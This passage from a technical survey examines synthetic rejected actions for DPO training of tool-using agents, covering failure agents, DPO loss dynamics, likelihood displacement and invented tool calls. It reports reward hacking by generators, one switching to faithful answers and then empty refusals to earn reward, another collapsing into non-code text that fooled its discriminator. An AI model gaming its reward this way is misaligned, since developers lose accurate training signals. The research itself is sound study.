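| ScienceWorld | ETO | 75.3% | 19.3% | 5.4% | 22% |
| ScienceWorld | Failure agent | 49.9% | 36.0% | 14.1% | 28% |
| InterCodeSQL | ETO | 58.7% | 37.7% | 3.2% | 8% |
| InterCodeSQL | Failure agent | 45.8% | 46.7% | 7.5% | 14% |

The failure agent produced more hard negatives on all three benchmarks, but much of the increase came from failing more often. On WebShop, its typical failure was no closer to success than ETO's, and a smaller proportion of its failures were near-misses. On the other two benchmarks, its failures were closer to success. They were also more varied, as measured by distances between numerical representations of the trajectories.

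The failure agent still succeeded in 40 to 50% of its attempts because its training also teaches it to do the task. DPO favours the higher-reward failure in every pair, and nothing in the loss penalises a reward of 1. The agent's successes use computation but can't serve as rejected trajectories.

### Effects on the target agent

Jung and colleagues tested the target agents on new tasks and reported average rewards, scaled to 100. ScienceWorld has two test sets, one with variations like those in training and one with unseen variations.

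| Model and training | WebShop | ScienceWorld, seen | ScienceWorld, unseen | InterCodeSQL | Reported average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, SFT | 59.2 | 47.3 | 41.9 | 30.8 | 44.8 |
| Llama-2-7B, PPO | 64.2 | 59.4 | 51.7 | 52.4 | 56.9 |
| Llama-2-7B, ETO | 63.0 | 65.6 | 55.5 | 49.4 | 58.3 |
| Llama-2-7B, failure agent | 66.7 | 69.7 | 62.0 | 53.8 | 64.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, SFT | 63.9 | 43.6 | 40.8 | 12.7 | 40.3 |
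| Qwen3-4B, ETO | 65.7 | 58.6 | 55.2 | 58.8 | 59.5 |
| Qwen3-4B, failure agent | 72.5 | 65.1 | 58.5 | 69.1 | 66.3 |

The reported average of 64.1 is an arithmetic error. The four scores in that row average 63.1, which cuts the lead over ETO from 5.8 points to 4.7. The PPO scores for ScienceWorld come from earlier papers, so the PPO row mixes results from different experiments.

Adding the failure agent improved on ETO in every column for both models, with the largest gain, 10.3 points, on InterCodeSQL with Qwen3-4B. With the larger Llama-2-13B, the gain was 4.2 points on WebShop and 1.9 on the seen ScienceWorld tasks, but only 0.2 on the unseen ones. The unseen tasks showed the largest gain for Llama-2-7B, so the evidence that near-misses help an agent generalise is uneven.

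A second agent adds parameters and trajectories, and either could explain the improvement. To test this, Jung and colleagues replaced the failure agent with one of the same size that was trained to succeed, using expert trajectories and its own failures. On WebShop, the target agent scored 66.7 with the failure agent, 62.8 with the success-trained agent, and 63.0 with ETO alone, so adding a second success-trained agent did not improve the score. This is the best evidence that training on failures matters in itself, although it comes from 200 test tasks on a single benchmark.

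### The cost of environment rewards

Written pairs save interaction with the environment, but training a generator this way gives up part of that saving. Jung and colleagues' method does not train a critic, but both agents must act in the environment to produce new failures. If each agent attempts every WebShop training task once per round, three rounds take about 9,700 attempts.

The rewards must also distinguish one failure from another. In τ-bench, every failed conversation scores 0, so failures can't be ranked into pairs for the failure agent to learn from. A developer could award partial credit in the shop for steps such as opening the order and obtaining the customer's "yes", but would then have to decide how many points each step earns. If the points were badly chosen, the failure agent would learn to collect them in ways that have little to do with nearly succeeding.

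Jung and colleagues also pair whole trajectories, so they lose the credit assignment that comes from comparing two actions at the same state.

### Learning from examples of bad behaviour

A generator can also learn from a collection of bad answers, without an environment. *MACPO* (Lyu, Yan and colleagues, 2024) did this for dialogue, using three weaker models with 7 or 8 billion parameters each to try to improve a stronger one with 70 billion. Fine-tuning each model on undesirable replies produced a "negative" version of it. The strong model's negative version learned from bad replies written by the weak models' negative versions.

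Lyu and colleagues trained the strong and weak models on preference pairs, using DPO plus an SFT term. In each round, the strong model's chosen replies came from the weak models, and vice versa. Each model's rejected replies came from its own negative counterpart, which stayed frozen throughout.

An independent reward model gave the strong model's replies an average score of 59.5 after the first round, 67.4 after the second and 67.9 after the third. The score may have barely risen in the third round because the frozen negative models were outdated, but the supply of good replies could equally be responsible. When Lyu and colleagues used one weak model instead of three, the strong model began to worsen after the second round. They attribute the difference to the greater variety of good replies from three models.

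The source of the bad replies mattered too. Performance dropped substantially when the strong model trained against the weak models' bad replies instead of those from its own negative counterpart. This fits Kim and Lee's reasoning that a model learns more from bad replies it could have produced itself. In the shop example, a developer could fine-tune a copy of the agent on records of badly handled conversations, without running new attempts. But the copy would learn the mistakes in those records, which may not be the ones the agent makes after several rounds of training.

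### Searching for the target's weak points

A fixed generator can still follow a changing target if a search steers its output. Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, used such a search to find bad answers that a reward model scores too highly. They first trained a policy $\pi^-$ on a preference dataset with the labels flipped, so that it learned to write the kind of answer people reject. The search then builds an answer token by token. From the most probable next tokens under $\pi^-$, it picks the token $y_i$ with the largest value of

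$$r(x, y_{\le i}) + \alpha \log \pi^-(y_i \mid x, y_{<i}),$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y_{\le i}$ is the answer up to and including that token, and $r$ is the score from the reward model under examination. The second term keeps the text fluent, and $\alpha$ sets its weight. A filter retains a bad answer only if the reward model scores it above the good answer to the same prompt. Pathmanathan and Huang added these answers to the training data with the correct labels and trained the reward model again.

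They used the search to repair a reward model, and nobody appears to have shown that it works for an agent. The obvious adaptation would be to replace $r$ with the agent's tendency to choose an action, and search for bad actions the agent still favours. The generator would then need no further training as the agent changed.

The results are only modestly encouraging. The search was clearly better than simpler methods at finding good answers that the reward model scores too low. For bad answers that it scores too high, which correspond to rejected actions, random edits and prompting a large language model worked about as well as the search. After retraining, the reward model was more robust on average when Pathmanathan and Huang padded, repeated or misspelled text in the test answers, but its ordinary accuracy fell by 0.6 and 1.7 points on the two datasets.

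### Trivial failures and accidental successes

A generator rewarded for fooling another model into accepting mistakes can earn the reward by producing correct actions instead, since the other model will accept those too. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) describes a game in which a generator corrupts a correct reasoning step and tries to get a reward model to accept it. Each step has a ground-truth label, which can distinguish a successful deception from a step that is still correct.

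Yang and colleagues had no such label for their unsupported claims and had to build a substitute. Their detector examined each claim ten times. If $p$ is the proportion of attempts in which it spotted the problem, the generator's basic reward was

$$r = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } p = 0,\\ 1 - p & \text{if } p > 0. \end{cases}$$

The most useful claims were therefore those that the detector caught rarely but not never, since a claim it never caught might be impossible to learn from or might be true.

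Even so, the generator learned to write faithful answers and collect high rewards for them. Yang and colleagues added two checks, at least one of which a claim had to pass to earn any reward. It could omit the known correct answer to the question, or it could name a person, place or other entity that appeared in neither the question nor the document. The generator then began to refuse or write empty replies, which omit the correct answer without asserting anything false. They stopped this by giving such replies a reward of −1. In small samples, nine of ten responses were real hallucinations with all the safeguards in place, compared with none of ten without the two checks.

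A 2025 course report by Stanford students describes a more severe collapse. They trained a small generator of faulty Python code with PPO, rewarding it for failing unit tests, staying close to the correct program and fooling a discriminator, a second model that learned to tell correct code from faulty code. After nearly 2,000 training steps, the generator began to produce text that wasn't code, including strings of Russian characters. The discriminator hadn't been trained on anything like this text and gave it high scores.

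Many of the generator's edits were trivial even before the collapse. It commented out lines, renamed variables and, in one example, added a stray bracket. The bracket barely changes the program, but a parser detects it immediately, as it would a malformed tool call in the shop. When the students used code the generator produced before the collapse as rejected answers in DPO, the trained model solved 42.0% of the test problems at the first attempt. It solved 41.5% with faults inserted by simple fixed rules, and 36.5% without DPO. Reinforcement learning therefore gained almost nothing over the rules, at least for a small model and short programs.

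Jung and colleagues avoid some of these problems by taking their labels from the environment. An attempt with a reward of 1 never enters the set of failures, and the preference for higher-reward failures helps avoid trivial ones. But a wrong reward produces a wrong label. In one InterCodeSQL example, the failure agent was asked for the reviewers who gave a film more than three stars. It wrote a working query and returned the correct list, but the attempt counted as a failure because its reward was 0.75. Jung and colleagues call it an ideal hard negative. If it becomes the rejected trajectory in a pair, training makes a correct answer less likely.

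## How direct preference optimisation learns from a synthetic pair

DPO treats the label on each training pair as correct. How much a pair changes the agent depends on how likely the agent already was to take each action and on how much text the two actions share.

### From a reward to a loss

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, begin with the goal of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which is to find a policy that earns a high reward but stays close to the reference policy. For an agent that chooses an action $a$ in a state $s$, the goal is

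$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi(\cdot\mid s)}\big[r(s,a)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid s)\big).$$

Here $r(s,a)$ is an unknown score for how good the action is. For an agent, this score must include the action's later consequences, as a Q-value does. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the policy $\pi$ has moved from the reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and is zero when the two agree. $\beta$ controls how strongly the objective penalises this divergence.

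This problem has a known solution:

$$\pi^*(a\mid s)=\frac{1}{Z(s)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid s)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(s,a)}{\beta}\Big).$$

The best policy takes the reference probabilities, multiplies those of good actions by more than those of bad ones, and divides by $Z(s)$ so that they add up to 1. Computing $Z(s)$ would mean adding up a term for every possible tool call and reply, which is impractical. Rafailov and colleagues avoid this by solving the equation for the reward:

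$$r(s,a)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid s)}+\beta\log Z(s).$$

The Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of paired comparisons, then connects rewards to preferences. It gives the probability that a judge prefers $a^+$ to $a^-$ as $\sigma\big(r(s,a^+)-r(s,a^-)\big)$, where $\sigma(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$ turns any number into a probability. Both actions belong to the same state, so both rewards contain the same $\beta\log Z(s)$, which cancels in the subtraction. Actions from different states would have different $Z$ terms that would not cancel, which is another reason why a pair needs a shared state.

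What remains depends only on the policy. Writing $\pi_\theta$ for the agent in training, define the margin

$$m=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a^+\mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a^+\mid s)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a^-\mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a^-\mid s)}.$$

The DPO loss is the average of $-\log\sigma(m)$ over all pairs. It falls when the ratio of the chosen action's probability to the rejected action's rises relative to the same ratio under the reference policy.

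In the original procedure, the reference policy generates both answers in a pair, and people label them. In the synthetic recipe, an expert supplies one action and a generator the other. When the pairs don't come from the reference policy, Rafailov and colleagues recommend first training it on the chosen answers, to reduce the mismatch between the policy and the data. The recipe's SFT step does this for the expert's actions, but the agent may still be very unlikely to produce the generator's actions.

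### The weight on each pair

For one pair, the gradient of the loss is

$$-\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a^+\mid s)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a^-\mid s)\big].$$

A training step moves against this gradient, so it pushes the probability of the chosen action up and that of the rejected action down. The factor $\sigma(-m)$ weights the pair. It starts at ½ because the agent and the reference policy are identical at first, which makes $m=0$. It approaches 1 if the agent comes to favour the rejected action much more than the reference policy does, and approaches 0 if the agent's preference shifts far enough towards the chosen action. When Rafailov and colleagues removed the weight, the model could degenerate.

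The weight fades slowly if $\beta$ is small. With $\beta=0.1$, it falls to 0.1 only when the odds of the chosen action against the rejected one have grown by a factor of $9^{10}$, or about 3.5 billion. If human judges preferred $a^+$ only 80% of the time, the loss would be lowest at $m\approx1.4$, but a synthetic pair always has the same label, so a larger margin always lowers the loss further. Developers therefore have to decide when to stop training, for example by testing the agent on new tasks along the way.

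### One update in the shop

Suppose that after SFT the shop agent guesses more often than it looks things up. In the water-bottle state, it looks up the order with probability 0.30, exchanges a guessed item with probability 0.60, and does something else with probability 0.10. That 0.10 includes a 0.001 probability of cancelling the order.

We treat these as separate actions, each with its own adjustable score, or *logit*. An action $a$ with logit $z_a$ has probability $e^{z_a}$ divided by the sum of $e^{z_b}$ over all actions $b$. In this setting, a DPO step raises the chosen action's logit, lowers the rejected action's logit by the same amount, and leaves the others unchanged. The table shows the result when that amount is 1. In the last column, only the chosen action's logit changes.

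| Action | Before | Guess rejected | Cancellation rejected | Nothing rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 0.300 | 0.718 | 0.538 | 0.538 |
| Exchange a guessed item | 0.600 | 0.194 | 0.396 | 0.396 |
| Anything else | 0.100 | 0.088 | 0.066 | 0.066 |

Rejecting the guess raises the probability of the look-up from 0.30 to about 0.72. Rejecting the cancellation raises it only to about 0.54 and leaves the guess at about 0.40, nearly the same result as using no rejected action.

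The example is idealised because it gives each action a separate logit. A language model writes actions token by token with one set of parameters, so changing the probability of one action affects others, in this state and elsewhere. The example therefore can't show one of DPO's best-known failures, in which training lowers the probability of the chosen action. This often happens in real models, but it can't happen if the chosen action's logit rises and no other logit does.

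### Pushing down what is already improbable

An easy negative can harm training as well as waste a pair. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, examine what happens when training pushes one output down without pushing another up. Because of the softmax, the formula that turns logits into probabilities, every other logit then rises in proportion to its current probability, so most of the gain goes to whatever the model already favoured. They call this the *squeezing effect*.

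In the shop example, lowering only the cancellation's probability, with a step size of 1, makes the agent more likely to make its usual mistake. The guess rises from 0.60 to about 0.68 and the look-up falls from 0.30 to about 0.25, assuming that the other actions are many and individually rare. Lowering only the guess's probability, with the same step size, raises the look-up to about 0.45, because the look-up is the most probable of the remaining actions.

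With separate logits, the upward push on the chosen action exactly cancels this side effect. In text, a tool call and a message begin in the same state, but after the first token where they differ, the model predicts from two different contexts and the two pushes no longer cancel. Ren and Sutherland report that the probabilities of both the chosen and the rejected answer gradually fell during DPO, as did those of all the similar answers they tracked. The lost probability moves to the most likely token at each position, which may explain why some models repeat phrases after DPO. Longer SFT beforehand made the decline worse.

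Their analysis applies to generated negatives because an answer written by another model is likely to be improbable for the agent, and rejecting an improbable answer makes squeezing stronger. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that handle images and text, also traces the effect to easy negatives. The loss on such a pair may be small, but the weight often doesn't shrink enough to stop training from pushing down the rejected answer's probability.

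A developer can check for this before training by computing the agent's probability for each generated action, and then drop the very unlikely ones. The check takes one pass through the model per action and no interaction with the environment.

Squeezing describes a single training step, but a whole run can behave differently. In *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) took the answers a model gave after DPO and measured, at earlier checkpoints, whether each half of the loss was moving the model towards them. For prompts like those in training, the push towards chosen answers contributed most to this movement. For related but new prompts, that push contributed more early in training, and the push against rejected answers contributed more later.

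Early in training, the push against rejected answers moved the model away from its final answers, yet removing it at that stage lowered the model's win rate. Wang and colleagues interpret this early push as restraining the other half of the loss. Gradually shifting the emphasis from chosen to rejected answers raised win rates over ordinary DPO on the chat models they tested. So the push against bad actions is worth keeping, although its best strength may change during training.

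### When the chosen action loses probability

The DPO loss depends only on how probable the chosen action is relative to the rejected one. If training halves the probability of looking up the order and cuts the probability of guessing to a hundredth of its old value, the loss improves even though the agent now looks up orders less often. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this *likelihood displacement*, which they define as a fall in the average log-probability of the chosen answers during training even though the loss has also fallen.

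Whether displacement matters depends on where the probability goes. If it moves to the same tool call with its arguments in a different order, the agent does no worse. Razin and colleagues call displacement *catastrophic* when the probability moves to something much worse, and they produced it in runs that each used a single prompt and one-word answers. When they trained OLMo-1B, a small language model, to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 0.98 to 0.39, while "No", "Never" and "Maybe" gained. Each figure is an average over ten runs with different prompts.

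In their explanation, a model picks a word by summarising the text so far in a list of numbers, a *hidden embedding*, and comparing this with a similar list for every word in its vocabulary. To favour "No" over "Never", training moves the hidden embedding in the direction of "No" minus "Never". Both words express refusal, so the subtraction removes much of what they share, and the remainder may no longer point towards refusal. The words that best match this remainder gain the most.

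For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity measure, the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. If $H^+$ is the sum of the hidden embeddings along the chosen answer, and $H^-$ the sum along the rejected one, then

$$\mathrm{CHES}=\langle H^+,H^-\rangle-\lVert H^+\rVert^2.$$

The angle brackets denote an inner product, which is large when the two sums point the same way. They tested the score on groups of 512 pairs from a public preference dataset. Chosen answers lost more probability in groups with higher scores and gained probability in groups with low scores. Edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one text into the other, did not predict the losses.

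In the most worrying result, safety training made models refuse unsafe requests less often. Razin and colleagues sampled two answers to each unsafe request from each model and trained it to prefer refusals. The models already refused often, so in over 70% of the pairs both answers were refusals, and one had to be labelled as rejected. After DPO, the refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT.

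An agent developer could make the same mistake by pairing two cautious actions. If the chosen action is looking up the order and the rejected one is asking the customer for the order number, training might move probability from both to the guessed exchange. Nobody appears to have tested this with tool calls, but pairing the look-up with the guess is safer because they are different kinds of decision.

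A hard negative should therefore be an action that the agent is likely to take but that the model does not represent in nearly the same way as the right action. These requirements can conflict, and a generator prompted to stay as close as possible to the right answer will tend to meet only the first.

The damage may also be greater for agents than for chatbots, because in many states an agent has only one correct tool call, while a chatbot that loses one good phrasing usually has others. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) connects displacement with earlier findings that DPO tends to harm mathematics and reasoning, where only a few answers are correct.

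Reports of displacement do not all describe the same thing. *ACPO* (2026) tracked models for images and text during DPO, using the implicit reward, which is $\beta$ times the log-ratio of the agent's probability to the reference probability. The reward of the chosen answers rose briefly and then declined to about +2, while that of the rejected answers fell to about −25, so the rejected answers produced nearly all of the margin of 27. Because the chosen answers still had a positive reward, they were more probable than at the start and had lost only part of an earlier gain, which is not displacement as Razin and colleagues define it.

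### Protecting the chosen action

The most common remedy adds an SFT term to the loss:

$$-\log\sigma(m)-\alpha\log\pi_\theta(a^+\mid s).$$

The second term grows whenever the chosen action becomes less probable, regardless of the rejected action's probability, and $\alpha$ sets its strength. Its gradient doesn't shrink as the margin grows, unlike that of the DPO term. Jung and colleagues used it with $\alpha=0.1$, except on pairs of two failures, because these contain no good action to protect.

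In the refusal experiment, an SFT term prevented the fall in refusals, but refusals rose more when Razin and colleagues removed similar pairs, keeping only the 5% with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores. Keeping up to 15% gave similar results, but the refusal rate fell again when they kept more. A developer who filters this way may discard most of the generator's output, but should lose fewer pairs if they are built to contrast different decisions than if they are sampled from one cautious model.

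DPO-Positive, which Pal and colleagues proposed in 2024, intervenes only when it has to. It subtracts a penalty from the margin, proportional to

$$\max\!\Big(0,\ \log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a^+\mid s)}{\pi_\theta(a^+\mid s)}\Big).$$

The penalty is zero if the chosen action is at least as probable as it was in the reference policy. If the look-up's probability has fallen from 0.30 to 0.15, the expression equals about 0.69. Making the guess less probable still lowers the loss, but until the look-up is back at 0.30, making it more probable lowers the loss by more than it would under ordinary DPO. DPO-Positive discourages the chosen action's probability from falling below its starting level, whereas an SFT term keeps pushing it higher. An SFT term is the better choice if the reference policy rarely takes the right action, because preserving a low starting probability is of little use.

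Another approach replaces the Kullback–Leibler penalty. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) looks for measures of distance from the reference policy that prevent displacement while keeping DPO's simple form.

The evidence for any particular DPO variant is weaker than the number of proposals suggests. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) cites a 2026 comparison by Li in which none of 20 variants beat the original after correction for multiple comparisons. That result concerns general performance, and adding an SFT term may still be a sensible precaution when the developer can see the probabilities of the chosen responses falling. Logging those probabilities during training adds almost no overhead.

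### Nearly identical tool calls

Tool calls bring a problem of their own, because a wrong call can differ from the right one by a single character. Suppose the shop agent has opened the order, found bottle B3 and obtained the customer's "yes". The chosen and rejected actions might be

`exchange_item(customer="C17", bought_item="B3")`

`exchange_item(customer="C17", bought_item="B4")`

Cui and colleagues ran DPO on pairs like these, built from their error checklists, before settling on KTO. Their training curves show the gradient shrinking towards zero. The log-probability of the wrong calls falls, as it should, but so does that of the correct calls.

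The weak gradient is better explained by its two halves cancelling, which their derivation also shows. The text before the item number is the same in both calls and has the same context, so the upward push from the chosen call and the downward push from the rejected call are equal and opposite. Only the "3" and the "4" get a clear signal, and the text after them adds a faint one. They also attribute the weak gradient partly to a margin near zero, but that can't explain it on its own, because a margin of zero gives the pair a weight of ½, the weight every pair starts with.

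The gradient would also shrink if training had succeeded and the weight on each pair had fallen, so the shrinking gradient alone doesn't prove that training failed. The falling probability of the correct calls is stronger evidence, although it doesn't show how many more mistakes the agent would make.

That fall probably comes from the text after the point where the two calls differ. Both calls end with the same quotation mark and bracket, but in slightly different contexts. Suppose the model gives the closing bracket a probability of 0.99 after "B3" and 0.95 after "B4". The chosen call pushes the bracket's logit up by $1-0.99=0.01$, and the rejected call pushes it down by $1-0.95=0.05$. If the network treats the two contexts almost alike, the net push is −0.04, so the correct ending becomes less likely. The effect on one token is tiny, but a long call has many tokens after the error.

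KTO replaces the single weight for a pair with one weight for each answer. In the version that Cui and colleagues use, the loss for a good answer $y_w$ and a bad answer $y_l$ to a prompt $x$ is

$$\lambda_w\big[1-\sigma(\beta(\rho_w-z_0))\big]+\lambda_l\big[1-\sigma(\beta(z_0-\rho_l))\big].$$

Here $\rho_w$ and $\rho_l$ are the log-ratios of the agent's probability to the reference probability for the good and bad answers. The constants $\lambda_w$ and $\lambda_l$ set how much each answer counts, and $z_0$ measures how far the policy as a whole has drifted from the reference policy. Cui and colleagues argue that KTO raises the logits of correct tokens as long as the good answer has the larger weight.

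The condition is not quite strong enough, because with the closing bracket above, the good answer's weight must be more than five times the bad answer's before the net push turns positive. With equal constants, the two weights are equal at the start of training, so KTO has no advantage over DPO on such a token at that stage. The bad answer's weight then shrinks as its probability falls. When $\beta(\rho_l-z_0)$ reaches −3, with the good answer still at the reference point, the ratio is about 5.5. KTO therefore seems to help mainly by pushing down less hard on bad calls that the agent has already learned to avoid.

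Another remedy is to leave the shared text out of the loss. *DRIFT* (Liao, Song and Lu, 2026) masks the longest sequence of tokens that appears in both answers in the same order, and applies a DPO-style loss only to the remaining tokens. For the two exchange calls, only the "3" and the "4" would remain. The closing bracket would be masked, so the loss would no longer lower its probability.

They tested this on summaries, using the model's own earlier output as the rejected answers, and added a second loss that rewards the model for giving each word of the correct summary a high probability somewhere in its output. They scored the results with ROUGE-1, which measures word overlap with a reference summary. Averaged over five datasets, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model scored 44.00 after SFT and 47.29 after one round of the full method. Without the mask it scored 46.49, so masking accounts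 for 0.8 points of the 3.3-point gain.

Summaries are long, and there is usually more than one good one. Tool calls share more of their text and have fewer correct versions, so masking could help more with them, but Liao and colleagues did not test it on agents. Masking also can't fix a badly chosen pair. If the rejected action differs from the chosen one only by a stray bracket, the mask leaves only the bracket to learn from.

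### Learning the format instead of the decision

DPO can reduce the loss through any difference between the two actions. Suppose the generator writes a guessed exchange and also omits the closing bracket. The pair is meant to train the agent to look up the order, but avoiding the missing bracket is easier to learn. With $\beta=0.1$, a fall of 30 in the log-probability of the malformed ending raises the margin by 3, and the weight drops from 0.50 to about 0.05. The weight applies to the whole pair, so the push against choosing the exchange tool also shrinks to a tenth of its original strength, even though the agent has only learned to close its brackets.

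Several errors on HiTEC's checklist are format errors, and Cui and colleagues found that formatting mistakes made up a much smaller share of Llama3-8B's errors once HiTEC was in use. Reducing format errors is useful, but a developer who also wants better decisions can teach the format through SFT or separate pairs, and use only well-formed calls in the pairs that teach decisions.

Length can have the same effect as a formatting error. The log-probability of an action is a sum over its tokens, so small reductions across a long rejected message can add up to a large margin. If the log-probability of each token in a 40-token message falls by 0.5, the total falls by 20, the margin rises by 2, and the weight drops to about 0.12. The agent may have learned only to avoid the wording of the message, and the preferred action, a ten-token look-up, may not have become any more likely.

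Length scaling divides each log-ratio by the number of tokens in its action:

$$m_{\mathrm{len}}=\frac{\beta}{|a^+|}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a^+\mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a^+\mid s)}-\frac{\beta}{|a^-|}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a^-\mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a^-\mid s)}.$$

The same message then contributes an average of 0.5 instead of a total of 20. The margins become much smaller, so developers usually need a larger $\beta$. The scaling may also reduce displacement, since Razin and colleagues noticed that in pairs with high CHES scores, the rejected answer was often longer than the chosen one.

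*The Alignment Tax Is Graded* combines length scaling with an SFT term and reports that the chosen answers largely kept their probability. It attributes this to the SFT term but does not test the scaled loss without it, so the scaling's contribution is unknown. Length scaling doesn't remove the need to balance messages and tool calls across the pairs.

### Training against invented tool calls

*The Reasoning Trap* (Yin, Sha and colleagues, 2025) applied DPO to an agent that had a serious problem with inventing tools. The agent was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, trained with GRPO on artificial tasks that required several tool calls, following the existing ReCall method. Training made it better at the tasks but also far more likely to make up a tool when it had none.

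They measured this on 296 tools, with two requests for each. In one test the agent had no tools, and in the other it had a single irrelevant tool, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. The right response in both was to admit that the request couldn't be met. A second model judged the responses and counted one as a failure if the agent invented a tool, misused the irrelevant one or made up the information.

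In the DPO pairs where the necessary tool was missing, the chosen response said so and the rejected response invented the tool and its output. In the other pairs, the tool was available, and the chosen response called it correctly while the rejected response refused to help. These pairs were meant to stop the agent from learning to refuse everything. A reversed pair would serve a similar purpose in the shop.

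| Agent | Failures with no tools | Failures with an irrelevant tool | Task reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| GRPO without written reasoning | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
| GRPO with written reasoning (ReCall) | 90.2% | 100.0% | 0.45 |
| ReCall, told not to use missing tools | 87.5% | 98.9% | 0.44 |
| ReCall, then DPO | 55.8% | 71.4% | 0.34 |

An instruction in the prompt barely helped. DPO cut failures by 34 points in one test and 29 in the other, which is strong evidence that preference pairs can change a habit that instructions can't. But the task reward fell from 0.45 to 0.34, and the agent lost almost half of what it had gained from reinforcement learning. It still failed more often than the original model.

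Yin and colleagues conclude that reducing invented tool calls unavoidably makes an agent less useful, but one set of pairs and one DPO run can't show this. Their results are consistent with the conclusion. Across the table, higher reward always comes with more failures, and DPO seems to have moved the agent part of the way back toward lower reward and fewer failures. However, they did not try an SFT term, reinforcement learning that also rewards honest refusals, or any of the other remedies for displacement.

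The lost ability has at least two possible explanations. The agent may have become too cautious despite the pairs against needless refusals, or DPO may have lowered the probability of correct tool calls along with the invented ones (displacement). Needless refusals on the ordinary tasks would suggest excessive caution, which calls for more pairs in which the tool is available. Malformed or misdirected calls would suggest displacement, which calls for an SFT term or more distinct pairs.

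## Deliberately bad actions compared with the agent's own mistakes

Using a generator means running another model, writing its prompt and checking its output, so it is worthwhile only if it supplies something that the agent's own mistakes lack. In the DPO example, the shop agent guessed an item number 60% of the time after SFT, so a developer could collect guesses just by sampling its next action. These guesses would be in the agent's own style, and they would become rarer as the agent improved.

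### One sampled step at each expert state

Agentic-DPO uses only the agent's own mistakes as rejected actions. After the usual SFT, Chen and Yuille run five rounds of preference training. In each round, they take a new set of expert states and sample four actions from the current agent at every state. Of these, they reject the most probable one that parses and makes a different decision from the expert's. If none qualifies, they skip the state for that round.

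With the shop agent's probabilities, four samples include at least one guess 97% of the time. Once training has cut guessing to 2%, they include one only 8% of the time. In the other states, all four samples are look-ups and produce no pair, so training shifts to other mistakes without anyone rewriting a prompt.

Sound alternatives to the expert's action still pass this filter, and the problem grows as the agent improves. Suppose the agent now looks up the order 90% of the time, asks the customer for the order number 9% of the time, and guesses 1% of the time. Even if asking works as well as looking up, it would be the rejected action in about 31% of such states, while guessing would be in only 3%, so the agent would mostly learn to avoid a sound action.

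The loss combines DPO with an SFT term. Chen and Yuille call this term an anchor and give it a weight of 0.5. They set $\beta$ to 0.008 and divide it by the square root of the longer action's token count to adjust for length.

### One decision in several formats

A model trained with DPO can learn to prefer a format instead of a decision. Chen and Yuille address this with policy-preserving augmentation (PPA), which writes the same pair in several formats. A tool call can appear as plain text with an "Action" label or as structured data between tags, and the tools can have their original names or new ones. In τ-bench, `find_user_id_by_name_zip` becomes `lookup_customer_by_name_zip`. These two choices give four versions of each pair, and they pick one at random each time they train on it.

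The chosen action, the rejected action and the list of tools all change together, so the agent can never tell from the format which action is better. If the shop's `exchange_item` sometimes appeared as `swap_product`, learning to avoid the word "exchange" would not help the agent.

PPA also changes the history by inserting an earlier wrong call and the resulting error message. It then trains the agent to choose the same expert action as before. This gives the agent some practice in continuing after a mistake, which expert trajectories rarely include.

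### How much the sampled mistakes contribute

Chen and Yuille tested three sizes of Qwen3.5 on StableToolBench (use of a large collection of tools), the retail tasks of τ-bench, and Mind2Web (single steps on recorded websites). The scores are percentages averaged over three runs.

| Model size | Training | StableToolBench | τ-bench retail | Mind2Web |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | SFT | 57.1 | 18.0 | 35.4 |
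| 2 billion | SFT with PPA | 83.4 | 22.1 | 42.1 |
| 2 billion | Agentic-DPO | 90.9 | 35.2 | 52.3 |
| 4 billion | SFT | 65.2 | 20.4 | 38.6 |
| 4 billion | SFT with PPA | 82.0 | 26.5 | 46.1 |
| 4 billion | Agentic-DPO | 91.3 | 38.5 | 54.5 |
| 9 billion | SFT | 78.5 | 21.7 | 45.6 |
| 9 billion | SFT with PPA | 92.2 | 23.8 | 52.4 |
| 9 billion | Agentic-DPO | 94.1 | 41.4 | 64.4 |

The smallest model's rise from 57.1% to 90.9% on StableToolBench is weaker evidence for learning from mistakes than it looks. SFT with varied formats and no rejected actions accounts for 26 of the 34 points. However, Agentic-DPO without PPA reached 88.0%, so on this test either varied formats or rejected actions alone can produce most of the gain. PPA mattered more when Chen and Yuille renamed tools, added irrelevant ones or reworded the instructions. On those altered tests, the smallest model scored 85.5% with PPA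 and 76.6% without it.

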